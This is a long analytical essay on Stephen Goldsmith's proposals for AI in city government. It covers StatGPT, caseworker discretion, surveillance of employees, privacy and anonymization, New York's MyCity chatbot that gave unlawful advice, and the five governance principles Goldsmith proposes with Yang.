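In Valencia, Spain, the regional government used a system called SALER to flag possible financial irregularities in public contracts. Civil servants treated alerts as a starting point, could overrule them, and told the technical staff how to improve the warning signs. The supervisor Goldsmith describes uses software in a similar way, to decide which files to read. But the inspectors in Valencia had trouble understanding the model's logic and weren't sure who was responsible for the result.

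Two Swedish municipalities, Mölndal and Malmö, automated routine steps in applications for social assistance. The software checked structured information and suggested decisions, while caseworkers handled exceptions and unclear applications. In Malmö, caseworkers had time for more follow-up meetings with clients. This is the paper's best support for the idea that automating routine work leaves staff more time for people. The caseworkers helped write and adjust the automated rules, so some of the benefit may have come from their control over the system.

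Denmark's experience was less encouraging. Caseworkers in its job placement service saw a score predicting each client's risk of long-term unemployment. They could disregard the score and discussed borderline cases together, but they said the scores encouraged them to focus on "easier" clients. One likely reason is that caseworkers with limited time can place more people by helping those already close to finding work. The people who most need help then wait longer, even though caseworkers still make their own decisions. Goldsmith and Yang note a similar finding from Swiss employment agencies.

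The cases show that people can keep making decisions when software does part of the work. Goldsmith and Yang don't report whether workers in any of the cases ended up with both more discretion and more accountability. They ask for research to test this, using surveys of officials and records of how often employees follow or override a recommendation. They suggest that Boston's 311 system could supply such records.

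### From the Boston experiment to StatGPT

Goldsmith already had an early example, from Boston's 311 data, of employees using generative AI themselves. OpenAI's software suggested examining case times and comparing neighborhoods, and it could also draw the charts and maps. Garces and Goldsmith saw a chance for officials to spend less time on computation and more on unequal service, but they admitted that public employees would need better data skills to check whether the software had followed the right steps.

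A competent analyst would have made both suggestions. The advantage was that an employee could get them without waiting. But comparing neighborhoods can mislead in the same way as comparing inspectors. If one neighborhood reports mostly potholes and another mostly dead trees, the second may wait longer on average even if the city treats every type of request equally. An employee also needs to know how a case gets its closing date. In Atlanta, where the system closed chatbot reports at a deadline, an analysis of closing times would partly measure the deadline. Garces and Goldsmith describe no repair or policy change that followed from the experiment.

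Data-Smart City Solutions dates the StatGPT idea to the same year, 2023. *Transforming City Operations with StatGPT* (Goldsmith, 2025) begins with the earlier Stat meetings of New York's police and Baltimore's city departments, where managers had to explain why robberies were up on a block or restaurant inspections were down. Goldsmith credits the meetings with exposing hidden problems, and notes that crime fell sharply in New York and that Baltimore saved millions on overtime. Crime also fell in many other American cities in the 1990s, so New York's decline alone doesn't show how much the meetings helped.

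In a column for Data-Smart City Solutions, Goldsmith and Garces point out that even the best Stat programs depended on forceful leaders and a small team of analysts. With StatGPT, a sanitation supervisor could check for herself whether missed trash pickups increase after snow, and whether rodent complaints follow. Mid-level supervisors could compare their units with others that do similar work. In Stat meetings, officials would examine an issue such as housing across several departments instead of questioning one department at a time. The city would approve useful prompts and share them with its staff.

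This would spread the analysis more widely, but the old meetings also worked because whoever asked the question could order a manager to fix the problem. A garbage truck driver who learns why pickup on a street is always late can't change the route. Garces said on the podcast that AI could help such a driver write a memo that persuades "their boss or their boss's boss". That is useful, but the boss still makes the decision, so StatGPT depends on workers having accountable discretion.

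The idea has mostly produced prototypes so far. At the 2025 Harvard workshop, teams from 14 cities (10 according to the column) built about 15 custom GPTs in roughly two hours. These are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and reference material. The group at Seattle's table designed a "chatalyst" that answered questions about 311 data with charts and maps. Garces said the organizers had told everyone from the start that the tools weren't meant for regular use, and that they would spend the next six months deciding which were worth developing.

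Data-Smart City Solutions' *Enacting StatGPT*, a workbook by Betsy Gardner and Marcelle Momha, turns the exercise into steps that other cities can follow. One of its three areas for AI is "standardizing work", which fits awkwardly with a program meant to give employees more discretion. An inspector would save time with standard forms, but the problem in Queens would return if decisions were standardized too. A journal article of the same name by Momha and Gardner offers "a strategic opinion" drawn from the workshops and presents its examples "not as finalized blueprints".

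### When workers don't control the tools

Samantha Shorey, who studies workplace automation at the University of Pittsburgh, agrees that AI could relieve overworked public employees of tedious tasks. But she argues that when workers have little control over a new tool, it brings new kinds of errors and more work. She cites a survey in which more than 75 percent of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. Those workers may still have saved time overall, since a tool can add ten minutes of checking and remove an hour of typing.

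Shorey's account of call centers is harder for Goldsmith to answer. If a chatbot handles the easy questions, employees spend all day on difficult cases, often with callers whom the chatbot has already frustrated. She also reports that chatbots shorten calls overall and let workers concentrate on specialized cases, so residents may get better service while the job becomes more exhausting. Goldsmith has recommended this division of labor for 311 since 2017, and usually presents the harder cases as a benefit to the employee.

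Shorey also questions whether a city can separate paperwork from judgment so neatly. New Hampshire has explored a chatbot that would interview people who have lost their jobs, and their former employers, and then summarize the facts for a human reviewer. A caseworker who conducts the interview herself may hear a hesitation or learn that a client missed an appointment because a child was sick. The reviewer would still make the decision, but with less information, because she would see only what the chatbot asked about.

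The worker may also have less time to review. Nevada has been developing a tool to draft decisions for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals, and legal experts warned that reviewers might feel pressured to approve the drafts quickly. Citing the scholar Ben Green, Shorey adds that policies requiring human review tend to shift responsibility for the technology's failures to employees from the companies that build it and the agencies that adopt it.

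Most of Shorey's evidence on outcomes comes from older automation. In Indiana, online forms and a call center replaced interviews with experienced caseworkers, and denials of benefits rose by 50 percent. Goldsmith wants to keep the caseworkers, so the case doesn't refute him, but it shows what a government may do with a labor-saving system when money is short. His StatGPT paper opens with the pressure on cities to provide better services "using fewer resources". A mayor could use time saved on paperwork to give clients more attention or to leave a position empty.

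### Reviewing decisions or watching workers

The record that lets a supervisor review an inspector's warning can also be used to watch her all day. Goldsmith and Yang cite a study of Brazil's environmental military police, whose commanders used GPS and data dashboards to follow patrols in real time and check whether officers obeyed protocols. Officers said the dashboards pushed them to focus on what the system could measure, such as patrol frequency, and rely less on their own judgment. A health inspector who knows that an unusual warning rate leads to a talk with her boss may likewise fine the pizzeria, which would leave her with less discretion even though no rule forbids the warning.

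Workers can also protect themselves from this kind of oversight by obscuring data and dragging their feet, as legal professionals did in research that Goldsmith and Yang describe. If inspectors do the same, supervisors lose the accurate information that was supposed to justify giving inspectors more freedom.

Goldsmith told Harvard Kennedy School that "AI oversight cannot become surveillance" and called for clear limits on monitoring, but he hasn't spelled them out. A city might let supervisors see an inspector's decisions but not her minute-by-minute location, require a minimum number of cases before flagging anyone, and show the inspector her own figures so that she can explain them. As a partial safeguard, Goldsmith and Yang propose that employees be able to question or override AI output without penalty and record their reasons.

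They also want cities to find out which employees lack skills and offer job-specific courses, with mentors and equal access to the tools. Otherwise managers and central offices, which already have more technical staff, will gain the most power from AI. Garces puts more faith in practice, saying that trying a tool for 15 minutes can be the best way to learn how it works. The speed with which people built something at the Harvard workshop supports his view, but learning to catch a plausible mistake in a neighborhood comparison takes longer.

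Goldsmith advises mayors with good labor relations to start talking to unions now and to show that people will remain involved in every decision. He thinks the added discretion will help cities recruit younger workers who are comfortable with technology. He and Yang suggest temporary clauses in labor agreements that would let a city try new roles while protecting jobs.

Unions have reason to ask for more. To protect workers from supervisors, they won many of the work rules that Goldsmith wants to loosen, and a searchable record of every decision gives supervisors new power. A union could reasonably insist on limits to how supervisors use that record in discipline before it gives up those rules. Such talks could start from the example of Pennsylvania, where in 2025 the governor's office and the union that represents state benefits workers announced a group to evaluate AI from the employees'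 perspective. A similar group in a city health department could help decide which records supervisors may see and how many cases they need before they question an inspector's judgment.

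## The risks he names and whether his safeguards answer them

In spring 2025 Boston asked its employees what worried them about generative AI. According to the City of Boston, 68.5 percent of those who replied named inaccuracy, the most common concern, while 50.6 percent named data privacy and 33.1 percent named job loss. Only a little over 20 percent of employees replied, and the city did not survey staff in the schools, police, fire department, public health or libraries. Those who named inaccuracy were therefore about one in seven of the employees asked, and those who didn't reply may think differently. The survey also didn't measure how often the tools go wrong.

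Goldsmith writes about inaccuracy and privacy too. With Juncheng Yang, he adds that a city can lose trust by raising hopes it can't meet.

### Wrong answers and rubber stamps

Goldsmith writes in Vital City that most city data sits in old systems that don't communicate with each other, and that until cities fix them, "faster answers will just be faster wrong answers". He also worries about managers who "rubber-stamp whatever the algorithm suggests". His safeguards are strong human oversight, training, and a simple way for residents to question a decision.

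Human oversight protects less against bad data than against careless managers. If violations recorded by one department don't appear on a health inspector's screen, she can read everything there and still give a warning to a restaurant that has already had five.

To counter over-reliance on software, which researchers call automation bias, Goldsmith and Yang want cities to write down which decisions a person must make, based on the stakes and whether the city can reverse a mistake. They also recommend regular reviews and public registers of the algorithms in use. They acknowledge that registers are usually voluntary and often omit policing and fraud detection, and that a poor audit can give "false assurance". A city could test its reviewers more directly by slipping 20 drafts with known mistakes into their work. If they approve 15, they are missing most of the mistakes they are supposed to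 catch.

Boston's policy on generative AI is stricter for some decisions. It forbids city employees to use the technology to determine who is eligible for a service or benefit, or to evaluate job applicants. For everything else, the employee remains responsible for the result. The ban keeps managers from rubber-stamping the software's recommendations on eligibility and hiring, but a strict reading might also rule out chatbots like the ones in Memphis, which help case managers answer questions about benefits they don't know well.

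### The MyCity chatbot

When a resident acts on a chatbot's answer, no employee has reviewed it. New York released its MyCity chatbot in fall 2023 so that business owners could look up city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it recommended breaking the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the bot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020. It suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

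An owner who followed this advice would have broken the law before anyone at city hall saw the answer. The right to question a decision, one of Goldsmith's safeguards, wouldn't have helped, because the city had made no decision and the owner had no reason to suspect a mistake.

The city corrected some answers, seemed to limit the questions the bot would take, and added a notice telling users not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. Users therefore had to check the answers themselves, even though they had come to the bot because they didn't know the rule. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner responsible for small businesses, on the danger of wrong answers. After mentioning an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer led to a lawsuit, he told a panel that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

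The bot stayed online until Zohran Mamdani became mayor. In January 2026, while looking for budget savings, he called it "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, a small part of the $100 million New York had spent on the wider MyCity project. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that project "poorly managed", and better management might have caught the bot's errors sooner. New York hasn't given up on the technology. By July, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), the mayor faced calls both to expand its use and to restrict it.

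Goldsmith does not make the comparison with MyCity himself. His Vital City article about Mamdani's New York, published three months after the city removed the bot, proposes an AI "front door" for new restaurants, but neither that article nor his paper with Yang mentions MyCity. *People Powered Gen AI*, by Williams, Beery and colleagues including Goldsmith's frequent co-author Santi Garces, treats the bot as a warning about weak human oversight.

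They also report a suggestion that fits chatbots better than general review does. At a workshop in Boston, a city official wondered whether the software could compare its own answers to a question and send the question to a 311 employee when they didn't match. A person would then handle the doubtful cases without having to read every reply. The check would miss consistent mistakes, though, because a bot that gets the law on tips wrong every time would produce matching answers.

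### How often current models guess

MyCity's errors date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. They still differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives October "hallucination rates" of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model that knows more can also guess more. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon but had a higher hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge on this test, but that ranking is weak evidence of how often it guesses.

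To calculate these rates, the firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts the share it answered wrongly instead of declining, so the rates don't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 of every 100 questions correctly, got about 5 wrong and declined about 37.

The test also makes models answer from memory. A city chatbot should find the relevant passage in an approved document and answer from it, so its error rate could be far lower. But it can still use an outdated page or leave out an exception. Boston's search draws directly on boston.gov, and the city warns that it "can occasionally provide unexpected results". A tendency to guess probably matters most when the documents don't contain the answer and the software should send the person to 311.

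A city could measure how often its chatbot gives wrong answers before launching it. Its lawyers might write 300 questions with approved answers, and testers would count wrong replies separately from refusals. Even if the bot answered all 300 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 1 percent. At 1,000 questions a day, that would mislead up to ten people daily. For subjects like wages and tips, the bot could display a paragraph written by a lawyer instead of composing its own. The phone line in Marion County worked much the same way, reading out what was in the file.

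### What anonymizing protects

Goldsmith wants cities to use much more data about people. He and Swope write that, because of anonymized phone data, "nearly everyone is a sensor", and a city can learn who uses its parks, rides transit or visits from out of town. They also want cities to make suggestions as online shops do, such as directing someone who has just bought a dog license to a nearby dog park. In Vital City, Goldsmith complains that privacy rules "written for a different era" keep useful data locked up.

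Goldsmith is more cautious in his writing with Yang. They warn of "surveillance creep", in which digital systems expand in the name of efficiency and reduce people's autonomy and trust. They want each city to define what personal data it may collect, how it may use that data and how long it may keep it. Cities, they argue, should collect as little personal data as possible, anonymize it and restrict access to it. They also want residents to know when their data helps train an AI system, and to be able to see, correct or erase that data where the law gives them that right.

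These rules are sensible, but anonymizing protects some kinds of data much better than others. Phone records without names still show each phone's movements, and knowing where a phone is at night and during the day can be enough to identify its owner. Suppose a city has 100,000 phones, 1,000 residential blocks and 500 work areas, which makes 500,000 possible pairs of home and workplace. If people were spread evenly across those pairs, about four in five would be the only person with theirs. Real people cluster, so fewer would be unique, but anyone who knew where a neighbor lived and worked could still, in many cases, find that neighbor's records and see where else they went. The risk is much lower if the city receives only totals, such as 400 visitors to a park on Saturday.

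Removing the username from a public post does little to hide who wrote it, because anyone can search for the wording. New Jersey can't make its linked benefit records anonymous when it uses them to find eligible families, because it has to know whom to contact. Those families' privacy depends on limits on who can open the records and what else the state may do with them. Reusing the dog license for a new purpose is harmless, but reusing a Medicaid record in the same way could reveal an illness.

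### Whether residents can refuse

Goldsmith and Yang want residents to receive notice of how a city uses their data, which is different from asking for consent. They mention consent only in a list of legal uncertainties that hinder good data governance. Goldsmith and Swope don't discuss it, although their "no-burden" feedback raises the question, because a resident who doesn't have to do anything has no chance to refuse. Someone who complains about a playground on Instagram has made the complaint public but hasn't agreed to let a company collect her posts and classify them for city hall. People who avoid 311 because they fear the government might also stop posting once they learn that their posts are being collected. Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that unclear uses of data may keep residents from taking part.

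Asking everyone for consent first would defeat some of the best uses. New Jersey is looking for families who haven't applied, and many of them would never see the consent form. The state could instead explain in its first letter which records it matched, and let the family opt out of future matching. A sensor that measures only air quality needs no one's permission, because it records nothing about individuals.

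Boston does require its employees to get everyone's informed consent before an AI tool takes notes at a meeting. They may also put the most sensitive data only into tools the city built itself. This rule partly answers a problem Garces and Goldsmith raised in 2023, when they wrote that relying on private technology partners brings "challenging questions" about privacy and security. For social media, a city could buy only neighborhood totals from its vendor, not lists of individual accounts, but it could then no longer check a theme against the original posts.

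### From responsiveness to trust

In the Responsive City Cycle, listening is supposed to lead to action, and action to trust, though Goldsmith and Swope say this "will not happen automatically". They suggest tracking satisfaction with the roads as a sign of trust, but this can be misleading. A driver may like the new asphalt on her street and still believe the city paves rich neighborhoods first.

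Williams and colleagues distinguish two sources of trust. A resident can trust a city because paying a parking ticket online always works, or because she thinks the city shares her values and can see how it makes decisions. Reliable transactions are fairly easy to provide, and confidence in one service can spread to others. Shared values are harder to establish, but Williams and colleagues consider them arguably more important when a city wants people to take part in public decisions. Boston's feedback on its website search concerns the quality of a transaction, while Oakland's paving formula is closer to a question of values, since residents could see who would get the money and object.

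The evidence that AI itself builds trust is thin. Goldsmith and Swope cite a Boston Consulting Group report that calls generative AI a potential "trust multiplier", and research suggesting that trust falls when governments can't solve local problems. That research supports fixing the problems, with or without AI. Goldsmith and Yang cite a study with 507 sets of responses in which virtual assistants made people more willing to deal with public agencies, especially people with good digital skills. But someone may use a chatbot just to avoid a queue, so willingness isn't quite the same as trust. Williams and colleagues write that mistakes like MyCity's contributed to a general mistrust of government chatbots, but they don't measure it either.

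None of these sources compares trust in a city before and after it adopted AI. A city could make that comparison by introducing a repair agent first in randomly chosen neighborhoods. It would ask residents in every neighborhood, including people who never use the agent, the same question about trust beforehand and again a year later. Comparing the two groups of neighborhoods would separate the agent's effect from that of a new mayor or a bad winter.

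Trust could also fall. Goldsmith and Yang warn that expectations of fast, personal service "can easily outpace the actual capacity of public agencies", and that many local governments may struggle to handle the extra messages AI brings in. Suppose a city receives 1,000 repair requests a month and completes 800. If reporting by photo raises the requests to 1,500, and better scheduling raises the repairs to 900, the city makes more repairs than before but completes 60 percent of requests instead of 80, and disappoints 600 people a month instead of 200.

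They propose that the city say in advance how it will use what people tell it, and then report what it did. They think credible replies matter more than the volume of participation. This should work well for suggestions about a park. With a backlog of sidewalk repairs, the city might honestly have to reply that a repair is two years away. Residents may prefer that to silence, but the city still needs more crews or money to clear the backlog.

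### The five principles

Goldsmith and Yang end with five principles, which they expect cities to adapt to their own laws, politics and labor relations. The table gives one of the several measures they attach to each principle, and the risk that measure seems most likely to reduce.

| Principle | Example of a measure | Risk it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to AI for employees | Survey skills and tools across the city, then train people for their own jobs | Inaccuracy, where an employee checks the output |
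| Adaptive administration | Agree with unions on trials that have an end date | None directly, though a trial can expose errors early |
| Data governance | List and audit the city's data, and limit what it collects and keeps | Privacy, and wrong answers that come from bad records |
| Human-led decisions | Write down which decisions belong to people, and let staff override the software | Rubber-stamping, but not a chatbot's direct reply to a resident |
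| Citizen oversight | Publish plain summaries of each AI system, and report how residents' comments were used | Trust, and privacy if residents can change what the city collects |

The safeguards are most specific on privacy, although they leave a gap on consent. The measures for trust tell residents what the city is doing but don't give it more capacity to act. Most of the measures against inaccuracy rely on an employee seeing the software's output before the public does, and MyCity had no such employee. Citizen oversight could help there, since Goldsmith and Yang want public chatbots to collect feedback as well as answer questions, but users can report only the mistakes they notice.

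The principles also include no rule for when a city should switch a system off. New York kept MyCity online for nearly two years after reporters showed that it gave unlawful advice, then removed it during a search for savings. In keeping with Goldsmith's habit of measuring a service before changing it, the public summaries could include each chatbot's latest accuracy test results, the error rate of the staff who answer the same questions, and the error rate at which the city will take the bot down.
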